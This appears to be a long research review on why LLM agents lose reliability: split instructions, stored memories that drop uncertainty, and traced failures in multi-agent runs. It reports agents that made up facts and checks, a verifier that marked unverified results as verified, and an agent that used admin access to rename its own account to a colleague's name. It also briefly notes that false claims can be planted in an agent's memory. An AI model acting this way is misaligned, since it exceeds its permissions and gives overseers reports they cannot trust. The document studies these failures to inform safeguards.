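Small differences early in a conversation seem to cause much of the variation. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Lowering it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model received complete instructions. When the instructions were split across a conversation, unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Splitting an instruction into only two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable, though Laban and colleagues tested this on unusually complex instructions.

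### How a guess becomes a premise

Laban and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to models guessing missing details, answering too soon and then relying on their own answers. In the coding and arithmetic conversations, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. All 15 models showed this difference. This correlation does not establish that answering early lowers scores, because models may answer early on the problems that are easiest to misread.

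The answers also grew longer with each attempt. By the end of a split conversation, they were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to the same request given in one message. Even the correct programs were 27 percent longer. Laban and colleagues think the models kept parts of their earlier guesses after the user had supplied the real details.

The best evidence is that restating all the shards at the end of a split conversation only partly restored performance. When the simulated user did this in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the shards together at the start. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining 14-point gap most likely comes from the conversation before it.

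*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that deleting a model's earlier replies restored part of its lost accuracy on split arithmetic problems. In one case, a detail the model had invented carried over several turns and led to a wrong answer. Here the model reuses the content of its earlier answer, which differs from self-conditioning, where earlier mistakes led to new addition errors.

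Besides guessing, another probable cause is that models neglect the middle of a conversation. When they summarized documents that arrived over eight messages, 20 percent of their citations were to documents from the last message and only 8 percent to those from the second.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers the rival explanation that the models misunderstand how the user is communicating. When a model makes a wrong assumption, the simulated user gives the next detail without correcting it, which the model may take as a sign that it was right. A real user might object, so the 39 percent figure may not apply to ordinary conversations. Laban and colleagues, however, expect real conversations to go worse, because real users can be unclear or leave out details. The lack of correction is realistic for an agent working alone, since nobody is there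 to object when it misreads a request and starts editing files.

### Results on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 of the original tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7 percent when the task came in one message and 55.4 percent when it was split across several, a relative loss of 40 percent. They scored only the final answer and included some small, older models, so this doesn't mean that the problem has grown. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96 to 93 percent and DeepSeek V4-Flash from 98 to 95, but on database queries both fell from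 above 90 percent to below 45.

Chen and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user suggests a requirement and then rejects it. In one example, a user who is buying four bags considers buying two but decides against it. Accuracy in these conversations was 47.4 percent, 8 points lower than without the suggestion. Just over half of this loss seems to come from the extra discussion, since adding two messages that only clarified a requirement lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Still, about 60 percent of the new errors contained the rejected content, so in those cases the models may have treated the suggestion as a premise even after the user rejected it.

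Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller loss when models could retrieve documents. They split 750 questions that require several facts and tested ten models on them. Answer quality fell by 11.7 percent, and unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. Some of the loss came from worse searches, because rewording a question changed which documents the system found. But even when the system retrieved all the supporting passages in both versions of a conversation, the split version scored 11.6 points lower. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average.

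Access to tools does not solve the problem either. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports losses of up to about 30 percent when the user's aims change during a conversation. The losses were particularly large in search and software engineering, even though the longer conversations allowed more tool calls.

Training seems more promising. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's own skill with complete requests to improve its handling of split ones. It closed 75 to 100 percent of the performance gap between the two, though the smallest model got worse at complete requests. The problem is therefore avoidable, even if most models still have it.

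### When every run settles on the same path

Unlike Laban's models, some agents behave almost identically each time they attempt a task. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) examined whether this kind of settling shows up inside the model before a run ends. Their agent, based on Llama-3.1-70B, made ten attempts at each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which many questions require facts from several documents.

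At step 4 of each run, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that a layer of the network computes from the text so far. They then calculated how similar these lists were across the ten runs on each question. They measured how much the agent's behavior varied by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by the mean. By this measure, runs of 12 and 13 steps vary much less than runs of 5 and 25.

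Questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35, which accounts for about 12 percent of the differences in variability between questions. Mehta and Datta found this after searching 55 combinations of step and layer, but the result held after correction for the search. The negative correlation also appeared in two other models and on a second benchmark. On HotpotQA, it appeared only for the easy questions (−0.57), not the hard ones (−0.02).

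Overlap in the retrieved articles explains much of the correlation. If ten runs retrieve the same articles, the model has read nearly the same text each time, so its hidden states should be similar whatever it has concluded. The similarity of the retrieved texts had a correlation of −0.63 with variability and predicted it better than the hidden states did. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for text similarity, the hidden states added no detectable predictive power.

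The similarity of the hidden states also wasn't a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The agent was right in at least 80 percent of runs on 62 questions and almost always wrong on another 21, usually with the same wrong answer. Average similarity was 0.90 for the first group and 0.93 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent got 75 percent of these 83 questions with consistent results right, hardly better than its overall accuracy of 70 percent.

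I suspect that some of the 21 answers marked wrong were right, because this comparison required answers to match the reference text closely. When Mehta and Datta scored answers more leniently in a later experiment, the standard agent was right 92 percent of the time and consistently wrong on only four of 100 questions. The finding that wrong runs look as settled as right ones may therefore rest on fewer than 21 real mistakes.

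That later experiment tested whether telling an agent to commit makes it steadier. After step 3, Mehta and Datta added a prompt that told the agent to choose a strategy and stick to it, with the instruction "Do not change strategies or start over". A second group of runs received a neutral prompt of the same length, and a third received no added prompt.

| Added prompt | Variability of run length | Accuracy |
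|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Commit to a strategy | 0.095 | 90.8% |

Variability was 28 percent lower with the commitment prompt than with the filler. More than half of that gap arose because runs with the filler varied more than runs of the standard agent, which had no added prompt. Compared with the standard agent, the commitment prompt reduced variability by 15 percent, which was not statistically significant after correction. It did not improve accuracy, and the agent still gave wrong answers to all four questions that the standard agent consistently got wrong.

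A process is settled if repeating it leads to much the same result, and correct if that result is true. Ten runs that start from the same misleading article can all reach the same wrong answer. A settled process may also be unstable in Leitgeb's sense, which depends on how the agent would respond to new evidence. Mehta and Datta did not observe an agent rejecting a correction, so they could not show that any process had settled too early.

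Their measure may still help decide where to spend effort. Using three partial runs, it distinguished questions with variable runs from those with steady ones fairly well (0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An agent could search more on the variable questions, but it would need a separate check before trusting its answers to the steady ones.

### Asking instead of guessing

When only the user knows the missing detail, the agent has to ask, because more runs or more searching won't find it. Models often answer without asking. In Laban's database and tool tasks, they usually attempted a full answer after the first message, and a system prompt warning them that the request might be incomplete raised scores by only about 1 percent. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, likewise found that models produce commands before the necessary conditions are met, and that longer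 reasoning helps little.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, builds asking for clarification into the agent loop. A single confidence score can be low for two reasons. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because many shirts look alike, in which case it should choose carefully, or because it doesn't know the size, in which case it should ask. Matsnev therefore has the agent give separate numerical scores at every step for its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. If the uncertainty score reaches a set threshold, the software replaces the planned action with a request for clarification. Both scores and the agent's explanations stay in the context so that later steps can take them into account.

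Matsnev tested this on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half of the tasks lacked necessary details. He compared his method with two that used a single confidence score, one of which also kept the score in the context. He measured F1, which combines the share of clarification requests that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked for clarification. Averaged over five models, his method's F1 on ALFWorld was 73 percent higher than that of the method that didn't keep the score and 36 percent higher than that of the method that did. His method had the highest F1 for every model on WebShop and for four of the five on ALFWorld.

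These gains are relative, and an agent can easily raise its F1 by asking more often. Because half of the tasks are incomplete, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.67. F1 also doesn't account for what the agent asks or whether it then completes the task. The results support separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but they don't show how much asking improves the finished work.

The method requires no extra calls to the model, because the agent reports both numbers along with its action. The main drawback is that questions take up the user's time. If a question takes the user 2 minutes and a wrong guess would waste 40, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would waste only 5 minutes, the threshold rises to 40 percent. Agents tend to be overconfident, so one that reports a 2 percent chance of having misread the request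 may need to ask anyway.

Asking questions also makes the conversation longer, which can do harm, as the clarifying messages in Chen's experiment did. Laban and colleagues advise users to gather all their requirements into one message and start a new conversation. An agent could do the same after the user has answered its questions. The new message should contain only what the user said, because if it also includes the model's assumptions, the model will treat them as requirements in the next run.

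## Notes and memory stores that drop the doubt

When a user restarts a conversation from a model's assumptions, those assumptions become requirements. Something similar happens within a single long run when the agent later reads a summary, a note or a list of goals instead of its original thoughts and observations. If a guess was recorded there as a fact, the agent may no longer have the text that showed it was a guess.

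### Gemini's false goals in Pokémon

An early public example began in March 2025, when Joel Zhang, an independent developer, started streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game Pokémon Blue. Google describes the project in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Every 100 turns, the software replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it condensed the summaries. The agent also kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with contingency plans.

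At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini confused the two versions and several times concluded that it needed the Tea. It spent many hours searching for it or trying to give it to the guard.

*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for the worst cases, in which false statements about the game spread through the goals and summaries and took a very long time to correct. In one such case, the agent reasoned that entering and leaving a house might make a guard move. It also adopted a strategy of letting all its Pokémon faint to return to a Pokémon Center, although this costs half the player's money. A false claim that appears in both a goal and a summary can look well supported, even though the two are not independent.

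A second copy of Gemini reviewed the game every 25 turns and tried to point out false statements, but it read the same context as the player and caused some of the fixations. In a second full run, the prompt told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This prevented several false beliefs but may also have kept the model from using knowledge that would have helped. The agent finished the game both times, in 813 hours and then in 406.5. Google doesn't give a count of the false beliefs, so the runs show that an agent can get stuck this way but not how often.

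Agents have since become much better at these games. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* describes Claude Opus 4.7 completing Pokémon Red in May 2026, and Anthropic later announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. Among earlier models, Opus 4.5 kept writing mistakes into its notes during the 112,000 steps it spent in one building, and a commenter recalls that Opus 4.6 deleted a valuable description of a switch while tidying its files.

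The blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run* (2026) describes an early test in which a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. The model relied on that note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the blogger gave up on the run. The blogger then added a rule to the prompt that the model's notes were past guesses and that any claim of being stuck was a hypothesis to retest. Fable 5 later won the first gym badge under that rule, but there was no comparison run, so it is unclear how much the rule helped.

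### How a remark becomes a stored fact

Gemini's software summarized the agent's own play. Memory products do a similar job for agents that talk to users. After a conversation, a language model extracts short "facts", which the product stores and later retrieves when relevant. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how two such products, mem0 and LangMem, handle casual remarks.

Kwon gave both products five versions of a remark that a colleague named Alice had become an administrator. In one, the news came up in passing during a complaint about a broken coffee machine, and mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". Both products turned all five remarks into plain statements with no source. The choice of extraction model made little difference. With each of the four models Kwon tried in mem0, at least four of the five stored claims showed no sign of uncertainty.

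The paper calls these five remarks hedged, but none contains a word such as "probably". The products removed the context, which was that one user had mentioned something nobody had confirmed. Zep, a product that stores facts as a network of dated relationships, provides a better test of explicit hedges. It never turned "probably an admin" into an unhedged fact in twelve trials, but it dropped "rumor has it" in eleven of twelve. It also kept the original remark, so a later search could find both versions.

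Searching the store is unlikely to favor the hedged version. These products find relevant memories by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, "Alice is probably an admin" scored 0.91 for similarity to the unhedged claim, and a confident paraphrase scored 0.90.

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, August 2026) looked at a wider range of notes. Among notes made from conversational hearsay, 55 percent had lost some of the information about who made a claim, how sure they were and when it held, compared with 7 percent of notes made from business email. An automatic check also flagged five of eight notes that mem0 had made from hedged hearsay. The problem therefore seems to depend heavily on what people tell the agent, so an assistant that takes notes on hearsay needs more protection than one that handles business email.

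### The same false claim in different words

To measure the effect of wording alone, Kwon bypassed the memory products and put a false claim directly into an agent's prompt. The agent controlled access to a company's resources and could grant each request, deny it, or escalate it if it couldn't determine the user's clearance. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, were viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice was a viewer, but every version of the memory described her as an admin. Five models each handled 72 requests per wording, and the table shows the share they wrongly granted.

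| What the memory contained | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flat statement | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "A user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "System of record" as the source | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
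| "A user thinks" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A rate of 0.81 means that the agent granted every request open to an admin but not to a viewer. Except for Haiku, the models gave a user's word almost as much weight as an official record. This resembles the "as if" strategy from the army experiments of the 1970s, in which people treat a report as though its source were perfectly reliable. Yet changing "a user states" to "a user thinks" stopped every wrong approval.

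An agent with no other information about Alice's clearance has some reason to act on an unqualified statement. Kwon also points out that some companies might want their agents to rely on stored clearances, which would make granting access the correct policy. The more serious mistake happens earlier, when the memory product discards the information the agent would need to judge the claim. Readers of the Iraq estimate similarly couldn't see that its tonnage figure depended on two earlier guesses.

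When Alice really was an admin but a memory described her as a viewer without hedging, all three models in that test wrongly denied her every time, so they weren't simply inclined to say yes. When the memory included "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama stopped wrongly denying her, but GPT-4o mini still denied every request.

Some hedges also worked better than others. "Probably", "may" and "might" worked best, with average rates of wrong approval between 0.00 and 0.13 across the five models. Statements that nobody had verified the claim came next, at 0.00 to 0.27. Words for hearsay were weakest, at 0.27 to 0.54. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the models and reduced Llama's rate only to 0.68. This is a problem because a careful summary would often use that word for second-hand information.

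The models' explanations suggest two reasons for wrongly granting requests. In a separate run with "reportedly", three models each wrongly granted 19 requests. Sonnet mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of its explanations but still granted access. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned it, and tended to restate "reportedly an admin" as "an admin" before deciding, just as the debugging agent went from "probably the cache" to "since the cache". Kwon found these mentions by keyword search, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

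In a second task, an agent approved expenses using a remembered budget that was too high. The source of the figure again made no difference. All five models approved every over-budget expense, 0.38 of the total, whether the figure came with no source, from a user or from the system of record. Adding "probably" was much less effective than in the first task. It reduced the rate to 0.05 for Haiku, but the other four models stayed between 0.30 and 0.38. Only a statement that nobody had reconciled the figure brought every model to 0.05 or below.

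Stronger models seem to handle hedges better. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tested, wrongly granted 5% of requests on the basis of hearsay, compared with 41% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Three of the five main models date from 2024, and the tests don't cover the leading models of late 2026. One independent researcher designed all the scenarios, which are artificial. The models ran at temperature zero, so the rates are exact for these scenarios, but they don't show how often working agents make the same mistake.

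### A true remark that went out of date

A stored claim can also be true at first and become false later. Kwon also wrote longer conversations in which someone correctly mentioned early on that Alice had become an admin, before the talk moved to other subjects. Alice later became a viewer again. When the same conversation mentioned this change, mem0 and LangMem both updated their records, and the agent wrongly approved none of 16 requests.

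If the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the promotion as a current fact. An agent based on Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. Kwon concludes that the stored fact doesn't show how old it is, which isn't quite right for mem0. Its record dated the promotion to around June 19, 2026, so an agent that knew the current date could have questioned whether the information still held. LangMem's record said the promotion had happened "last week", which would be misleading a month later.

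Anyone who can write to an agent's memory could also plant a false claim, and preserving hedges would not help if the claim had none.

### Labels, warnings and second sources

The simplest remedy is to label the memory. Kwon added a note that the information had been recorded earlier and never checked. To see what drawbacks the note had, Kwon also tested cases in which the memory was correct and the agent should have decided for itself.

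| Model | Wrong approvals, no label | Wrong approvals, "unverified" label | Needless escalations with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The label helped the two Claude models but also caused many needless escalations. With GPT-4o mini, it prevented no wrong approvals and still made the agent escalate 14 percent of the requests it could have decided. In the budget task, the label also helped Llama, but again did almost nothing for GPT-4o mini and Qwen.

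The label did little, although "recorded but never verified" had stopped nearly all wrong approvals in the earlier test. Kwon suggests that a model can easily ignore a label next to a flat claim, but not doubt that is part of the claim itself. That is plausible, but the two tests differed in other ways, and none of the experiments varied only the position of the doubt.

A stronger warning told the agent that the memory was unreliable and that it should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong approvals in the access task fell to zero for every model. But every decision in that task depended on the memory, so agents following the instruction also escalated every request when the memory was correct. If five of every 100 stored clearances are wrong, an agent following this instruction escalates all 100 requests so that someone can catch those five.

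The problem disappeared when Kwon gave three of the models a second source, a company directory that listed Alice's real clearance. These models made no wrong approvals and no escalations, and they still granted legitimate requests. This held even when the memory was a flat statement with no warning, so the improvement came from the directory.

This was an easy version of the problem, because the directory was always right and the prompt described it as authoritative. An agent with such a directory hardly needs to remember clearances. Resolving a conflict between two sources of unknown quality is harder. The second source must also be independent, because a directory that had copied Alice's clearance from the agent's memory would have contained the same mistake.

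### Keeping the evidence behind a conclusion

Even when someone notices a mistake, the agent may be unable to correct it from its notes. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with small calculations. Suppose a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, for a total of $46. A model wrongly accepts that the pens cost $27 altogether and concludes the bill is $55. The software then reduces the conversation to a short note, and a later message tells the model where the error is without giving the right answer.

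A model can redo the sum if the note lists the items and their prices, but not if the note contains only "the total is $55". When the note contained only a wrong total, four of the eight models repeated it, although they would have declined to answer with an empty memory. The OpenAI and Anthropic models usually declined in both cases. But when they had to fill in a form that required a number, they gave the wrong total 72 to 100 percent of the time.

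Kwon's remedy is to keep the inputs and drop the conclusion, since the model can recalculate it. With a one-sentence instruction to do this, models recovered the right answer in 49 to 88 percent of cases when a weak model wrote the notes, and in every case when a leading model did. Padding the other notes to the same length didn't help. The method works only if the evidence is short enough to keep. When a note runs out of space and loses some items, the model may add up the rest and report a wrong total without warning.

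The debugging agent could use the same approach by recording the two timestamps it compared along with its conclusion that "the cache causes the bug". If it later discovers that it misread a timestamp, it can check whether the conclusion still holds, which it couldn't do from the conclusion alone. However, a long investigation produces far more evidence than a shopping bill, so the agent must choose what to keep before it knows which conclusions will turn out to be wrong.

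### Writing notes so that the doubt survives

A memory product could store every remark word for word. Kwon tried this with the remark about Alice, and only Sonnet became more careful. The other four models approved as many requests as before, perhaps because the remark contained no explicit hedge.

Changing the extraction instruction worked better. The default instruction was to extract durable facts that a later agent could rely on. The new version added that the model should keep any hedge or attribution and never turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. For hedged hearsay, the rate of wrong approvals fell from 0.45 to 0.10, while the rate of escalations rose from 0.35 to 0.70. The agent still acted without escalating on confident statements from reliable sources, so the new instruction made it more cautious only where the original speaker had been cautious. The extraction still dropped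 some hedges.

These notes were short, and an agent may later have to compress them again. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), a follow-up from August, examined which way of writing doubt best survives that second compression. It used 60 claims on subjects such as medicine, news and scheduling, each written in two ways. One of the claims was that a patient is allergic to penicillin, according to the patient's adult son, but nobody has confirmed it against the records. The first version of each claim put the source and the certainty in brackets after it, and the second put them on separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY.

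A model then compressed each note, together with seven unrelated ones, into a total of 25 words, or 12 in a harder version. It did this three times per claim at each length, giving 360 results per format. Another copy of the model, which didn't know the original format, judged whether each result presented the claim as fact, as uncertain, or not at all. The table shows how often the results kept the doubt.

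| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Bracketed aside | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims for which fields did better | 37 | 30 |
| Claims for which brackets did better | 2 | 8 |

The advantage is about 15 percentage points for both models. At 25 words, Haiku turned 28 percent of the bracketed claims into plain facts, compared with 11 percent of those with labelled fields. It left out roughly half of the claims in each format. Leaving a claim out is safer than stating it as fact, because an agent with no note about an allergy may still ask about it.

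Kwon replicated the result, which matters because an earlier version with ten claims had found a difference of only 3.7 points. Kwon wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running the test, and again found an advantage for Haiku, of 15.6 points. But Kwon wrote both sets of claims, and all the models came from one company. The advantage was also small when the model had more room. Even with labelled fields, Haiku dropped the doubt in about 70 percent of cases.

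In further tests to find what made the difference, adding the labels helped Haiku by 9.7 points and Sonnet by 12.8, while making the note longer helped neither. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences did about as well overall as the labelled fields, but a simple program can check whether the fields are filled in. In *FACTWASH*, by comparison, word lists caught only about half of the lost hedges and attributions, because there are so many ways to express doubt. A program can't tell whether a field's entry is right, though, so a rumor marked "asserted" could pass the check.

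The format worked least well when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team says that the Helsinki office is responsible for a client, while the account plan lists Berlin. With only one SOURCE line, both had to fit into one cramped phrase, which the model tended to lose. Kwon suggests allowing several sources per claim but didn't test it. The CERTAINTY line is also coarse. "Hedged" could mean a probability of 0.6 or 0.95, so an agent adding up the uncertainties of its premises would need a number.

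The follow-up measured only whether the doubt survived, and no agent made decisions from the compressed notes. A CERTAINTY line is a label next to a flat claim, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen ignored that kind of label in the access task. The instruction to preserve hedges is the only one of the two note-writing methods that has reduced wrong approvals in a test so far.

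## Ninety-five failed runs of multi-agent systems

An agent can omit that a claim is a guess as easily in a message to another agent as in a stored note. In a multi-agent system, agents divide a task and send one another plans, findings and results, so each agent depends on claims it did not check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University, 2026) traces 95 failed runs of such systems from the step where a fault entered to the step where the failure became visible.

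### Waiting for Alex Turner

The study opens with a run in which a single agent, based on Amazon's Nova Pro model, worked in a simulated software company. This run is not one of the 95. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulation, in which agents can message colleagues over the company chat and another language model writes their replies.

The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the address of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. It had an administrator's login for the chat. It opened the user administration page with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two people with that name. The agent then guessed one address each for the repository and the company wiki and searched the web twice, without success. It then started a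 private chat with the wrong colleague, Mike Chen, greeted him as Alex and asked for the repository's address.

After that, the software prompted the agent to go on 81 times, and each time the agent reported that it was still waiting for Alex's reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

The agent had accepted that Alex had its question, and every later turn relied on that claim, though the top of the conversation showed that the message had gone to someone else. Alex's silence was also evidence against the claim. Suppose the agent was initially 95% confident that its message had reached Alex, and that Alex, having received it, would reply with probability 0.2 at each turn. By Bayes' theorem, the agent's confidence should fall below 50% after 14 turns without a reply. Wang and colleagues suggest simpler safeguards, such as checking the recipient's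 name before sending and asking for help after a fixed number of identical turns.

### From the origin of a fault to its symptom

Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, a collection of failed attempts at questions for general assistants. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the collection. In 29 of these runs the system was Magentic-One, in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns it to others that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. In the other 59, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for each question. The last seven runs come from MAD, a collection of logs from several systems.

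Wang and colleagues define the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and the symptom as the step at which the system gave its wrong answer or the run stopped. In the Who&When runs, the median origin came 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67 percent of the run. In a 50-step run, that would put the origin at step 9 and the symptom more than 30 steps later.

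In 42 percent of the failures, the trouble began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26 percent, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check it had never performed. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real value, and the tool reported success. In 11 percent, an agent misread or ignored something it had observed. Most of the rest began with faulty tools, defective instructions or garbled messages between agents.

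In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the mistaken claim and reused it. Most often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and the belief led to an action. Misread observations seem to have lasted longest, with a median of 8.5 steps between origin and symptom versus 5 for fabrications, though only ten runs began with a misreading.

### Contrary evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the runs (72 percent), something in the record contradicted the mistaken claim before the failure. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the fault entered the run. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These 60 runs are 88 percent of the 68 with contrary evidence. Agents acted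 on the evidence in only seven.

The two main systems failed in different ways:

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs studied | 29 | 59 |
| Median steps from origin to symptom | 18 | 5 |
| Origin was a fabrication | 7% | 39% |
| Contrary evidence before the failure | 90% | 64% |
| Someone or something flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |

Magentic-One's higher rate of contrary evidence may partly reflect its longer runs, which had more room for such evidence to turn up.

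An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31 percent). In 14 more, an agent only expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up. The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents repeated the same loop in a slightly different form.

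The finding that no response worked follows largely from how Wang and colleagues chose what to count. They studied only failed runs, and they recorded a fault as the origin only if its consequences reached the failure, which excluded any fault the agents had fully repaired. The agents did repair some errors in these runs before a different one caused the failure. The 88 percent does not measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence, because the sample leaves out every run that agents saved by heeding it.

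The 72 percent figure is more informative because it means that in most of these failures, the system already had information that could have exposed the error. However, successful runs may also contain observations that seem to contradict a correct belief, such as an out-of-date web page. The study includes no successful runs, so we can't use it to estimate how many false alarms a checker would raise if it stopped at every apparent contradiction.

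Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have caught each fault. An independent checker that reads the unused evidence could have done so in 74 percent of runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67 percent, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting in 43 percent. A rule that every stored claim must have a source was the most direct safeguard more often than any other, mainly because it would have blocked fabrications. They made these judgments from the logs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the safeguards in place.

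### Why a restored agent can fail again

Engineers can often recover ordinary software from a failure by restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the origin would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to information that the agents shared, which restoring one agent does not correct.

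A checkpoint saves everything, including the agent's plan and assumptions. In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the question. A team restored from a checkpoint would read the same version and answer the wrong question again.

Repeating an attempt helps when the failure was an accident. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of making a careless slip at some step, the chance that it slips on three separate attempts is 0.1 percent. If a bad plan instead leads it to the wrong choice 90 percent of the time, the chance that all three attempts go wrong is 73 percent. Restarting a long calculation brought the error rate back down in Zhao's experiment, but the task supplied the plan and the model began from a correct intermediate result. An agent whose plan is at fault has to change the plan, or at least learn from the failed attempt which of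 its assumptions is in doubt.

Even in the 35 favorable runs, someone or something would first have to notice the error and find where it began. Checkpoints do neither, which is probably why the study counts them among the safeguards that could have caught the fault in only one run. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its effects on other systems. For example, restoring the agent that waited for Alex Turner would have erased its memory of renaming its account but left the new name in place.

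### How far to trust the annotations

Anthropic's model Claude annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one in full. It followed a written protocol with 38 fields and had to cite a specific step or line for each event it located. No person applied the protocol to the same runs, so we don't know how closely a human annotator would agree. Claude rated its own confidence as high for 38 runs, medium for 55 and low for two.

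A model can sometimes find the faulty step without understanding the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identified superficial cues in a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, that can point to the labelled step without any check against the rest of the run. Hindsight is also a risk, because the annotator knew that each run had failed and may have noticed contradictions more easily than an agent with many other observations to consider would have.

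Claude did not use the human labels in Who&When while annotating, so they can serve as an independent check. Three experts had marked the decisive error in each run, which Zhang and colleagues define as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The step Claude marked as the origin matched the experts' step exactly in 45 percent of the 88 runs and was within one step of it in 59 percent. Claude's step was later in 11 runs and earlier in 37, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption behind the decisive error.

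Agreement within one step was 66 percent for CaptainAgent and 45 percent for Magentic-One, but the lower figure is the better evidence because Magentic-One's runs were longer, which makes chance agreement less likely. The median CaptainAgent run in the sample had nine steps, and two steps picked at random from a run of that length are within one step of each other about 31 percent of the time. For Magentic-One's median of 33 steps, the figure is about 9 percent.

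The experts' labels are uncertain too. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first annotations and settled these cases by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds its benchmark on the premise that a single failure can have several reasonable attributions.

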